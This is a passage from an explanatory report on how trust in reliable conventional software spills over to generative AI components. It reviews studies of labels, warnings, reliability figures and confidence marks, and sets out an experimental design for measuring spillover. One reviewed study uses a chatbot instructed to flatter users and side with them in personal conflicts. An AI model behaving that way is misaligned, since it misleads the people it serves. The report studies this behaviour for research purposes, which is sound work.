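| Trust in the other rooms' automation | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use in the living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Use in the other rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

The number of voices affected how trust changed from room to room (p = 0.002) but had no significant effect on the pattern of use.

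Lopez and colleagues conclude that using four voices instead of one encouraged people to trust each component separately. With one voice, a fault in the living room coincided with changes in trust everywhere, which they interpret as system-wide trust. With four voices, trust changed only in the faulty room.

Lopez and colleagues also consider whether students with one voice were correcting trust that had been too low after the first 12 flawless trials. They grant that this explanation has merit but prefer their own, because trust in the good rooms changed when only the living room had become less reliable.

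That timing is weak evidence, because trust in a perfect component can also rise as people see more of its successes. Students used each room's automation in only about four of the first 12 trials, so they based their first ratings on little experience. Over the next 48 trials, the average student with one voice used each good room's automation about 24 times and saw it succeed every time.

The rival reading still leaves unexplained why students with four voices did not make the same correction. They may have had less evidence to learn from. On average, they used the automation in each good room about 17 times, and a different assistant reported the successes in each room. A student with one voice heard the same assistant report about 80 successes across the house and only about five failures, all in the living room. Lopez and colleagues argue that similar use in the two groups rules out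 a difference in exposure, but their test does not show that use was equal. Higher trust could also have caused greater use of the automation, rather than resulted from it.

### Which group judged the rooms more separately?

The answer depends on what "separately" means. Lopez and colleagues look for influence between components, and the four-voice group showed less of it. But the one-voice group showed more specificity, meaning its trust better distinguished good components from bad ones. By the end, its students trusted the good rooms 44 points more than the less reliable living room, compared with 18 points in the four-voice group. The actual difference in reliability was 40 percentage points.

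The closeness of 44 and 40 means little because they are in different units, but this does not affect the comparison between the groups. Both groups rated the faulty automation at a little over 20, but students with four voices rated perfect automation at only 42. Using four voices may have kept the students' judgements independent, but these students also had too little trust in the rooms that worked.

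Students' use of the automation followed the same pattern. Those with one voice used it 23 percentage points more often in the good rooms than in the living room, while those with four voices used it 13 points more often. In the good rooms alone, use in the second part differed between the groups by about 16 points, but the margin of error was roughly as large, so the experiment can't rule out a large effect of voices on behaviour or establish a small one. Lopez and colleagues also recorded how often students set a light by hand after handing it to an assistant, but this happened in fewer than one trial in ten, which left little room for a difference between the groups.

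The four voices were meant to prevent pull-down, but even the group that heard only one voice showed no pull-down. Its trust in the good rooms rose instead. The study therefore can't show that separate voices would help in the gauge and drone tasks where pull-down does occur. Lopez and colleagues also expect that their findings may hold only where people are free to choose how they use the automation.

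Giving a query writer human-like features, such as its own name and voice, might help users tell it apart from the database, but it might also make them judge it more generously. In Ross's experiment, trust in a weak aid rose most among people who believed that the aids were students. No experiment here tested both effects together.

### Different people, different biases

A design that suits the average user may be wrong for many people. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) describes an exploratory study by Chung and Yang of how people judged one agent in the presence of another. Some participants showed assimilation, in which trust in one agent moves towards trust in the other. Fewer showed a contrast effect, and others showed no bias. Chung and Yang argue that remedies should account for these differences.

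Suppose, for example, that half of a product's users overrate its query writer by ten points because they trust the database beside it, 30% rate it correctly, and 20% underrate it by ten points because it compares badly with the database. The average rating is then three points too high. A warning that lowers everyone's rating by three points corrects the average, but half of the users still overrate the query writer by seven points, and those who already underrated it now do so by 13 points.

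A design that stresses the difference between two components could help people who merge them judge each one separately, but it could also exaggerate the contrast for people who already see the weak component as worse than it is. Those people would waste time checking good queries. That usually does less harm than accepting bad ones, so a company might reasonably accept the tradeoff, but an average across all users would hide it.

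### Why telling components apart may not be enough

The table compares how the designs affected stated trust and behaviour. A dash means the results described here include no separate finding for that measure.

| What the researchers changed | Study | Stated trust | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about four gauge aids | Rice and Geels; Geels and colleagues | – | Better overall performance, but responses stayed largely system-wide |
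| Accuracy rates and feedback for four drones | Shaw; Walliser and colleagues | Ratings separated, but some pull-down remained | Little improvement in performance |
| Visual grouping | Bean, Rice and Keller | – | Worse performance with all subsystems |
| Colour, shape and size of drones | Kluck and colleagues | Still system-wide | Still system-wide |
| Names and suggested capabilities of drones | Lyons and colleagues | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
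| One or four voices | Lopez and colleagues | Trust in the good rooms rose with one voice and stayed level with four | No significant effect of voices |

A user who knows which component is weak still may not know which of its outputs are wrong. Suppose an analyst knows that the query writer is the weak part of the data assistant. If she reads a random quarter of its queries and spots four in five of the bad ones she reads, she catches only 20 of every 100 bad queries. If the assistant could instead point her to a quarter that contained 70 of those 100, she would catch 56. Both strategies depend on her distrusting the query writer more than the database, but the second also requires her trust to change from one query to the next, which Lee and See call temporal specificity.

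People also need a way to act on separate judgements. A student in the smart home could stop using the living-room automation and keep the rest. A manager who doubts the query writer can't reject its query and keep the number the database returned. She can read or edit the SQL if she knows how, ask a colleague, or discard the answer. If a screen shows her how reliable each part is but gives her no practical way to check the weak part, it may change her opinion of the product without changing how she uses its answers.

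There may also be good reasons to treat some components alike. Shaw suggests that component-specific trust may be more accurate only when the components do different things. If the same language model writes the data assistant's queries and summaries, an interface that presents them as the work of two independent specialists would hide that connection. The interface should separate components according to how they work, so the most useful distinction here is between the database and the model.

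A design that restores trust in the good components will not necessarily reduce reliance on the bad one, and reducing that reliance is usually more important for generative AI. In the smart home, students in both groups used the living-room automation less after it began to fail, so separate voices weren't needed for this. But an assistant had announced each failure and named the room, whereas a query writer gives no warning when it picks the wrong table.

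## Do labels on generated content change how much people rely on it?

Labels that identify content as AI-generated, or warn that it may be wrong, tend to change what people think of it more than how they use it. Marking specific claims looks more promising, but the evidence comes from small experiments that mostly marked real errors. No experiment varied the reliability of a conventional component beside the generated content, so none measured pull-up or pull-down. They tested whether labels change trust in generated content or reliance on it, regardless of where that trust came from.

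### Four labels and a strict test

| Label | Example in the data assistant | What the manager learns |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | "AI-generated" above the summary | A model wrote it |
| General warning | "AI can make mistakes" under every answer | Some answers are wrong |
| Reliability figure | "Right on 90% of test questions" beside the query | How many answers are wrong |
| Claim-level mark | Red shading on one condition in the query | Which part of this answer may be wrong |

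An origin label, a general warning and a single reliability figure look the same on right and wrong answers, so they can make the manager more cautious but can't help her tell which answers are wrong.

A component-level label should therefore pass a strict test. It should lead people to accept fewer wrong generated outputs, without making them accept fewer right ones or rely less on the deterministic parts. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, has a measure of how well a person separates right outputs from wrong ones:

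d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted).

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose the manager accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.03. After a warning appears, she accepts 80% of right answers and 43% of wrong ones. Her over-reliance has fallen by 17 percentage points, but her d′ is 1.02, so she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, she rejects 17 more wrong answers and 90 more right ones.

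### "AI-generated"

In the most thorough test of an origin label, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts, each with a claim and a picture, to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half of the claims were true, half of the pictures were AI-generated, and each combination appeared equally often. One group saw no labels, one saw "AI-Generated" on every generated picture, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the pictures. Participants answered yes or no to whether they believed each claim.

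The table combines the two groups that saw labels. Its percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the study's statistical model for a typical post. Each row covers different posts, so only the changes are comparable between rows.

| Post | Believed without labels | Change with labels |
|---|---|---|
| True claim, generated picture | 45% | −5 points |
| False claim, generated picture | 16% | −3 points |
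| True claim, human-made picture | 35% | +1 point (not significant) |
| False claim, human-made picture | 28% | +3 points |

The labels reduced belief in claims with generated pictures whether or not the claims were true. Participants' average d′, a measure of how well they distinguished true claims from false ones, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them (p = 0.046). Someone with no bias towards either answer would judge 59% of the posts correctly at the first value and 58% at the second. The loss is tiny, but a safeguard against misinformation should improve accuracy. Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, although it described only how the picture was made.

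Labels stating who wrote a persuasive text had no detectable effect on how persuasive it was. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

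The arguments raised support for the policies by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. Support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label (a difference of 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8), so the label probably removed at most about a fifth of the persuasive effect. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, so the study can't show whether a label helps people reject false ones.

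Other studies have found that origin labels lower stated trust. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of British adults, found that the labels lowered judgements of accuracy but had limited effects on anything else. The word "expert" in the label used by Gallegos and colleagues may explain why their participants' accuracy ratings did not fall. Li and Aral also found lower trust in search answers that people believed to be AI-generated, though that result was not very robust.

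*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes similar findings from social media. Labels that identified misleading posts only as AI-generated reduced belief in the posts but had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. It also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use made people less trusted. A company that labels its generated text may therefore seem less trustworthy than a competitor that doesn't, even if both use the same model.

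### What people forgive when a system is called AI

A label can also change how people respond after a system fails. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) reports three online experiments with about 1,500 people in total. Participants forecast students' grades or the prices of stocks and cryptocurrencies over 12 rounds, with help from a system. The researchers described it to some participants as "AI" that learns for itself and to others as an "algorithmic" system that follows rules. Both groups received equally accurate forecasts, which were nearly perfect except in the sixth round, when they were off by about 20%.

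After the error, people trusted the "AI" more than the "algorithmic" system, with average confidence of 67 versus 57 out of 100 in the grades experiment. For stocks, the gap was about seven points in the second experiment and about five in the third. It was small and not significant for cryptocurrencies, which participants had been told were harder to predict. Participants thought a rule-based system was more likely to repeat its mistake, which seems to be why they forgave it less.

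The names came with descriptions, so the "AI" label alone may not have caused the difference. The experiments measured stated trust and did not report whether people followed the later forecasts more often. Still, the result complicates the idea that an AI label makes people wary. A manager who knows that a model wrote a bad query may treat the error as a one-off, but if she thinks ordinary software wrote it, she may expect the error to recur every time, as it would with a deterministic component.

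### "May contain mistakes"

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, and a control group saw none. The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

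The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The two explicit warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people less likely to say they would return. But the warnings did not significantly reduce people's conviction that they had been right in the conflict or increase their willingness to make amends.

The warnings' effects on people's opinion of the chatbot and on its influence over them differed less than the paper's title suggests. The explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they had been right by a similar 0.08 or 0.09, though only the drop in trust was statistically significant. The data can't rule out a fall of about 0.2 in that belief, which is more than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for an effect worth caring about. The evidence against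 a useful effect is stronger for making amends, at least with the harshest warning, where an improvement of more than 0.09 is unlikely. Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the study can't show how the warnings would affect trust in good advice.

Most products use something closer to a fixed notice, like the one under ChatGPT's answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compares such a disclaimer with other interventions, such as highlighting uncertain text, on law school admission test questions and numerical estimates. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to keep accepting good advice. According to the paper, a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect as people get used to it.

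A notice about limitations can even reassure people. Li and Aral showed some participants the explanation that Google attaches to its AI search answers, which covers strengths and weaknesses and describes how high-quality web results reduce errors. On average, the explanation didn't change trust or willingness to share, but it raised both among people who had never used generative AI.

### Reliability figures

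People need help judging an assistant's reliability when they don't find out which answers were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted to the quality of an AI's advice over several conversations only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

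A published accuracy figure could supply some of the missing information, but few good studies have tested this with generated text. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) notes that, in earlier studies of AI-assisted decisions, telling people a system's accuracy could increase their reliance on it. This helps if they had been underestimating a good system, but people who see a high figure may stop checking, which is a reason to measure over-reliance separately. When Shaw gave students such figures for individual drones, their trust ratings differed between drones, but their performance improved little.

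In an experiment by Li and Aral, mock search pages displayed the percentage of other users who had supposedly found an answer helpful. The software drew this number at random, from 65% to 95% for some answers and from 5% to 35% for others. People trusted the answers with low scores less and were less willing to share them, even though the scores had no connection to accuracy. A company that displays a percentage therefore needs to make sure that it describes the component's actual work.

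A reliability figure would be more useful if it varied with the type of question. Suppose the query writer is right on 97% of the 800 questions that need one or two tables and on 62% of the 200 that need more. Its overall reliability is still 90%, but 76 of its 100 errors fall on the harder questions. A manager who reads only those 200 queries and spots four in five of the bad ones would catch about 61 errors. If she knew only the overall figure and read 200 at random, she would catch about 16. The vendor would have to test the query writer on the customer's own kind of data, because a public benchmark score could be far too high or too low for that data.

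### Marks on particular claims

In the second experiment of *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 120 people used an AI search tool to answer three questions about which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The tool usually gave correct measurements for the first two questions, but its first answer to the third was often wrong. Some participants saw plain text, others saw red shading on measurements in which the model had low confidence, and a third group also saw green shading on the other measurements.

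On the third question, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red shading and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the two easy questions was high in all three groups, so the shading did not noticeably reduce people's use of correct answers.

In the search logs, 19 people in the plain-text group asked the tool for the whole comparison at once. It answered the second question correctly and the third incorrectly, and only two of the 19 asked a meaningful follow-up on either. Among people in the groups with marks who also asked for everything at once, 5 of 24 followed up on the second question and 15 of 31 on the third, where red marks were more common. People rated the tool's reliability at about 4 out of 5 with or without marks, so the marks changed behaviour without clearly changing stated trust. Explicit warnings about flattery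 had nearly the opposite result.

Li and Aral also tested coloured marks in AI search, with far more participants, and found that the marks lowered stated trust and willingness to share. The drop was larger when people saw only low-confidence marks than when they saw both low- and high-confidence marks. No group saw only high-confidence marks, so the experiment can't show whether those marks lower trust by themselves. Participants who saw marks also clicked less and spent less time on the results. Li and Aral did not count how often people accepted an error, so this result doesn't contradict the one about cars.

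### Why low probability is not the same as error

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, which software can use to decide what to highlight. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 30 programmers at a large technology company each corrected three pieces of AI-written code, with a ten-minute limit for each piece. One piece had no highlights, one had highlights on low-probability tokens, and one had highlights on the tokens the programmers would most probably need to edit. To identify those tokens, the researchers had six other programmers correct the same code and recorded what at least four of them changed.

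| Measure | No marks | Low-probability marks | Likely-edit marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Marked tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| The same tokens left unchanged without marks | – | 77% | 54% |

Programmers finished significantly faster with the likely-edit marks than with the low-probability ones. The speed advantage of likely-edit marks over no marks was only borderline significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The last two rows compare the same tokens with and without marks. Likely-edit marks led programmers to change many more of those tokens, but low-probability marks made little difference.

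Low probability often means only that there were several good choices. If a program needs a name for a new variable and ten names would work equally well, each might have a probability of 10%, and the software would mark whichever one the model picked. In the experiment, low-probability marks fell on function names, comments and ordinary words such as "if" and "return" in correct code, and some participants began to ignore the marks. A model can also give a wrong token a high probability. For example, a model trained on thousands of databases that store the value "Female" might give that value a probability near 100% when writing a query for a database that stores "F".

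A mark helps to the extent that it is more common on errors than on correct output. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 queries are wrong, and that a mark appears on 70 of those and on 180 of the 900 correct ones. Then 28% of marked queries are wrong, compared with 4% of unmarked ones. If a quarter of the queries were marked regardless of quality, both groups would have a 10% error rate, and the marks would not help the manager find errors.

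The marks in the car experiment also came from token probabilities, but they were informative for two reasons. A car's length has one correct value, so when a model spreads its probability over several numbers, its answer is probably unreliable. Spatharioti and colleagues also gave the model the true measurements in advance for everything except the first query on the third question. This raised its confidence in correct answers, leaving low confidence mainly on wrong ones. The maker of a commercial search tool can't supply the correct answers in advance, so the gain from 26% to more than 50% is closer to a best case than to what we should expect in practice. The likely-edit marks had a similar advantage, because the researchers built them from people's corrections of the same three programs.

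### What people make of unlabelled content

When only some items are labelled, people may take the absence of a label as a sign of approval. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research by Pennycook and colleagues, who called this the implied truth effect. People who saw misinformation labels on some news content trusted the unlabelled content more because they assumed it had passed a fact check.

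Some of that extra trust can be reasonable. Suppose 300 of 1,000 news posts are false and fact-checkers label half of the false ones. About 18% of the unlabelled posts are then false, compared with 30% of all the posts. But readers would be wrong to assume that the checkers found everything, because 150 false posts still have no label.

In an experiment with AI labels on pictures, half of the claims were true whether or not the picture carried a correct label, so the presence or absence of a label was no reason to trust a claim more. Participants still believed false claims more often when they came with an unlabelled, human-made picture. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people either thought the platform labelled everything that was false or became so alert to AI that they forgot about misleading photographs. The second explanation resembles a contrast effect, in which ordinary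 pictures look safer beside labelled ones. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect in a study of labels on headlines, so it may not extend to text.

The coding experiment gives no sign that unmarked tokens benefited in the same way, or that marking some tokens made programmers less careful with the others. Programmers left 87% of unmarked tokens unchanged when likely-edit marks appeared elsewhere in the code. By a rough calculation, the published rates imply that they also left about 87% of those tokens unchanged when they saw no marks. Without marks, they left only 79% of all tokens unchanged, but that figure includes the tokens most in need of a change, which were the ones marked in the other condition.

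In one of the three programs, marking may have led people to submit an incomplete fix sooner. The only marked token was a stray "0". Deleting it made the program pass every test, but the program still failed in one unusual case that the tests did not cover. About as many people submitted this fix with the mark as without it, but those who saw the mark took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for those who saw no marks. Only a handful of people made the mistake, so the difference may be due to chance.

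Whether marks help the data assistant's manager catch more errors depends on how many queries she would read without them. Marks help if she has time for only a quarter of the queries. But if she used to read them all and now reads only the 250 marked ones, she catches 56 of the 100 bad queries instead of 80. This saves three-quarters of her reading time, which may be worth it, but she no longer reads 30 of the bad queries.

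In a hybrid system, if the product labels its summary "AI-generated" but leaves the table unlabeled, the manager may assume the table has been verified. The database produced the table by fixed rules, but a model wrote the query. "Database result of an AI-written query" would be a more accurate label for the table, though none of the experiments covered here tested that wording.

### Which labels pass the test?

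The studies in the table measured responses to both right and wrong outputs, or came close to doing so.

| Study | What people saw | Wrong output | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Origin labels on pictures | Believed less | Believed less |
| *To Rely or Not to Rely?* | Disclaimer or highlighting | Less over-reliance | Appropriate reliance generally no better |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Coloured confidence marks | More people avoided the error | Accuracy about the same |
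| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Marks on likely edits | Changed more of the marked tokens | Changed about as many of the other tokens |

Only the studies of claim-level marks meet the first two conditions, and both do so imperfectly. Spatharioti and colleagues measured whether people chose the right car, which is not quite the same as whether they accepted the tool's answer, and only one of their three questions was designed to produce errors. In the coding study, whether programmers tend to change a token is an imperfect guide to whether it is wrong.

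More detail does not automatically help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on interfaces that split up the advice of an AI that was right in 75% of trials. People followed 67.8% of the right advice with one interface and 77.4% with another, but over-reliance also grew, with the share of wrong advice they followed rising from 56.2% to 64.6%. Their d′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, was about 0.3 with the first interface and 0.4 with the second. They made more good decisions overall with the second because most of the advice was right.

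The sources that Kim and colleagues attached to AI answers worked better than most labels because they reduced reliance on wrong answers but not on right ones. Unlike an "AI-generated" label, a source gives readers something to check the answer against.

None of these studies measured whether a label also makes people rely less on the deterministic parts of a system. A test could give people a data assistant with or without a label on the generated query, then count how often they accept a bad query and how often they recheck a correct table.

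### What Article 50 requires

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act deal mainly with origin. Companies that provide systems people interact with directly, such as chatbots, must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that other software can detect, with exceptions for uses such as standard editing. Organizations must disclose when they use AI to make deepfakes or to generate text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. They must also tell people when they use a system to read their emotions or sort them by biometric data.

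As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators on the market by that date until 2 February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. Parliament and the member states could change that proposal, so a company with an older system should check the deadline in the amended Act.

Most readers can't see a machine-readable mark, so it can't change what those readers rely on. The duty to label content visibly is limited. For example, a manager who pastes a generated sales figure into an internal report would not normally have to label it, because the report is neither a deepfake nor published to inform the public.

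Article 50 does not require companies to state how often their generated output is right. Two query-writing tools, one right 99% of the time and the other 60%, could satisfy it with identical notices. The Act does require accuracy figures in the instructions for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or credit scoring. Those instructions go to the organization that uses the system, and an ordinary AI sales assistant would not usually be classed as high-risk.

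## How can trust spillover in a hybrid system be measured?

A researcher can measure spillover by showing several groups the same generated outputs, changing only the conventional software beside them, and counting how many wrong outputs each group accepts. This experiment would mainly test for pull-up, and most of the methods it needs can be taken from recent work on AI advice. The primary outcome would be behaviour, with stated trust as a secondary outcome.

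### Six groups and one set of outputs

A study could use a tool for customer service staff at a mail-order company. The tool's conventional component looks up the total a customer has spent. Its generative component, a language model, reads the customer's emails and writes one sentence about what the customer wants, such as a refund for a lamp. Each participant works through 24 spending totals and 24 generated sentences in mixed order. They can accept a sentence, rewrite it, or open the emails to check it before deciding.

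The researcher generates the sentences in advance and picks 18 right ones and six wrong ones, which fixes the model's reliability at 75%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used this method. The researchers had GPT-5.1 judge whether used cars were overpriced and saved its answers before recruiting participants. They then chose three right answers for every wrong one. Each of the 240 participants saw 16 cars from a pool of 64.

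The groups differ in the lookup. It is always right for a third of participants and right 70% of the time for another third. The rest have no lookup and add up short lists of orders by hand, so that they have as many tasks as everyone else. After each order total, the screen shows the correct figure, so participants can learn how accurate the lookup is. They get no feedback on the generated sentences, because users of real products rarely do.

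Half of the participants in each lookup condition also see the label "Written by AI from the customer's emails" above the sentence and, if they have a lookup, "Calculated from order records" above the total. The three lookup conditions and two label conditions make six groups, and a computer should assign people to them at random.

The lookup and the model should deal with separate facts. In the used-car experiment, some participants saw one AI verdict based on photographs and another based on specifications, along with the overall advice. They followed the overall advice more when they could see that the two verdicts agreed, even though the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. If the order total and the generated sentence both bore on the refund, people might accept the sentence because the two matched in that case, rather than because of the lookup's track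 record.

### Why some people have no lookup

Suppose people accept 40% of the model's wrong sentences beside the reliable lookup and 25% beside the unreliable one. The 15-point gap shows that the lookup's reliability affects acceptance, but it has several possible causes. If people with no lookup accept 30%, the reliable lookup raised acceptance by ten points and the unreliable one lowered it by five. If they accept 40%, the reliable lookup changed nothing and the unreliable one lowered acceptance by 15 points. If they accept 45%, even the reliable lookup lowered acceptance, perhaps because the model looked worse by comparison.

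A company with a dependable database needs to know which of these is true, because only the first is pull-up.

To measure pull-down on the lookup, the researcher would need another group that uses the reliable lookup without the model. If people recheck correct totals more often when the model is present, the model's mistakes may have made them rely less on the lookup.

### Spillover and the label effect

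The main measure is a subtraction:

spillover = wrong outputs accepted beside a reliable neighbour − wrong outputs accepted with no neighbour.

The label effect is the change in that difference:

label effect = spillover with labels − spillover without labels.

The figures in this example are invented.

| | No neighbour | Reliable neighbour | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
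| With labels | 31% | 33% | 2 points |

The label effect is 2 − 10, or −8 points, so the labels removed four-fifths of the spillover. They barely changed acceptance among people with no neighbour, which suggests that they reduced the spillover specifically rather than simply making everyone more cautious.

A frightening label might instead cut acceptance to 22% with no neighbour and 32% with a reliable one. Over-reliance beside the reliable neighbour would fall by about as much as in the table, but the spillover would still be ten points, so the label effect would be zero. A company might be happy with either label, but a researcher who wants to know whether labels help people judge components separately needs to distinguish between them.

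Measuring spillover in percentage points can be misleading when acceptance is very low. The odds of accepting a wrong output are 1.56 times as high at 40% acceptance as at 30%. If a harsh label cut acceptance to 5% with no neighbour, the same odds ratio would give 7.6% beside a reliable neighbour. The spillover would then be only 2.6 points, although the neighbour's effect on the odds had not changed. Researchers should therefore report odds ratios as well. In the invented table, the ratio falls from 1.56 to 1.10, so the label reduces spillover on both scales.

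### Why right outputs count too

Pull-up can also make people accept more right outputs. Suppose the reliable lookup raises acceptance of right sentences from 75% to 85%, along with the ten-point rise for wrong ones. Out of 1,000 sentences, people would accept 75 more right ones and 25 more wrong ones. They would be worse off only if accepting a wrong sentence did more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

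Labels should likewise reduce acceptance of wrong outputs without reducing acceptance of right ones. Suppose people beside the reliable lookup accept 85% of right outputs without labels. With labels, their d′ (how well they separate right from wrong) rises from 1.29 to 1.43 if they accept 84%, but falls to 1.21 if they accept only 78%. The label effect on wrong outputs is −8 points in both cases, so it can't show whether people have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

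Counting rejections alone has the same problem. Participants in the used-car experiment overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice, so the override rate is not a good measure of healthy scepticism.

### How many people the experiment needs

Ross's estimate that a reliable neighbour raised trust in a weak aid by g = 0.24, or 0.24 standard deviations, is a reasonable starting point. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs

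2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.24² ≈ 272 people per group.

The label effect requires more people because it combines four group averages instead of two, which doubles its variance.

| Effect to detect | Size (standard deviations) | People per group | Groups compared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover as large as Ross's estimate | 0.24 | 272 | 2 | about 545 |
| Spillover half as large | 0.12 | 1,090 | 2 | about 2,180 |
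| A label that removes all of a 0.24 spillover | 0.24 | 545 | 4 | about 2,180 |
| A label that removes half of it | 0.12 | 2,180 | 4 | about 8,720 |

A six-group study with 545 people in each group would need about 3,270 participants. Even that may be too few, because Ross's estimate of 0.24 is for ratings, and her estimate for behaviour was close to zero.

Most studies are far smaller. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. The experiments averaged 309 participants. An experiment of that size split into six groups would have about 51 people in each, enough to detect a spillover of 0.55 standard deviations but not a spillover half that size.

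A warm-up round could reduce the number of participants needed. Every participant would judge some generated sentences before the lookup appears, and the analysis would adjust for how many they accepted. If acceptance in the two rounds correlated at 0.6, the adjustment would remove 36% of the variance and cut the required sample from 545 people per group to about 350.

The number of sentences matters as well as the number of people. In the used-car experiment, participants differed very little in their underlying accuracy, but the cars varied a lot in difficulty. If people judged a typical car correctly 65% of the time, they would be right about 82% of the time for a car one standard deviation easier and 42% for a car one standard deviation harder. A set of six wrong sentences could easily be unrepresentative, so each participant should get a different draw from a larger pool.

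### What to record while people work

| Measure | What the researcher records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A trust score for each component | People may rely on a component they rate poorly |
| Acceptance | The share of right and of wrong outputs people keep | They might have given the same answer unaided |
| Checking | Whether they open the emails first | They may check and still miss the error |
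| Overrides | The share of outputs they change or reject | Many of those outputs may have been right |
| Time | Seconds before each decision | A slow decision may reflect care, confusion or distraction |

The main measure should be how often people accept wrong outputs, because this is the harm itself. How often they check the outputs helps to explain why they accept them. If people who use the AI alongside a reliable lookup open fewer emails to check its outputs, they have probably become less watchful. If they open as many emails but accept more errors, they may be reading less critically.

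*Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how to correct for people who would have given the same answer without AI. Suppose 20% of people working without AI make the same mistake as the model, and 60% of people working with AI do. The AI has raised that share by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, so the acceptance rate is 50%. The spillover experiment mostly avoids this problem by comparing groups.

Another method is to have people answer alone, then see the AI's answer and decide whether to change theirs. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies did this. Researchers can then calculate how often people who were wrong at first switched to a correct AI answer, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong. For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure called weight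 of advice. If a manager first guesses 400 orders, the assistant answers 500 and she settles on 475, the weight is 0.75 because she moved three-quarters of the way to the assistant's answer.

But people don't normally write a query by hand before asking a data assistant to write it. Having to answer before seeing the output could also make people more careful than ordinary users, so spillover might look smaller than it is in practice. For hybrid software, it seems better to use the simpler procedure of showing people the output and recording what they do.

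Software logs can add detail about users' behavior without interrupting them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looks for signs of over-reliance in actions such as copying, pasting and scrolling. In an article-summarizing task, long runs of scrolling were characteristic of people with low over-reliance. Such signs depend on the task, so a researcher would have to check them against whether people actually accept errors. Decision times also depend on the interface. The used-car experiment made people wait at least 20 seconds per car, which discourages careless clicking but also hides any decision to accept that would have been faster.

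### What to ask about trust

Ratings can't replace these records. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described AI as unreliable, especially at mathematics, but relied on it heavily because it was available at two in the morning. Researchers still need ratings to find out whether spillover changes attitudes, and they should collect them separately for each component.

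The trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most often is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. Scharowski and colleagues tested it on 1,485 people, who watched videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that performed well or badly. The original scoring combines all the items into one number, which fitted the answers poorly. Separate scores for trust (seven items) and distrust (five items) fitted better, although one measure of fit still missed the researchers' own standard. The researchers concede that the split may partly reflect the negative wording of the distrust items.

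Combining trust and distrust into a single score can hide how spillover affects each one. Consider a newcomer who rates both trust and distrust at 2 out of 7 because she knows little about the model, and an experienced user who rates trust at 5 and distrust at 6 because he has seen it do very well and very badly. Their combined scores would be 3.7 and 3.8, even though a reliable lookup might raise the newcomer's trust and leave the experienced user's distrust unchanged.

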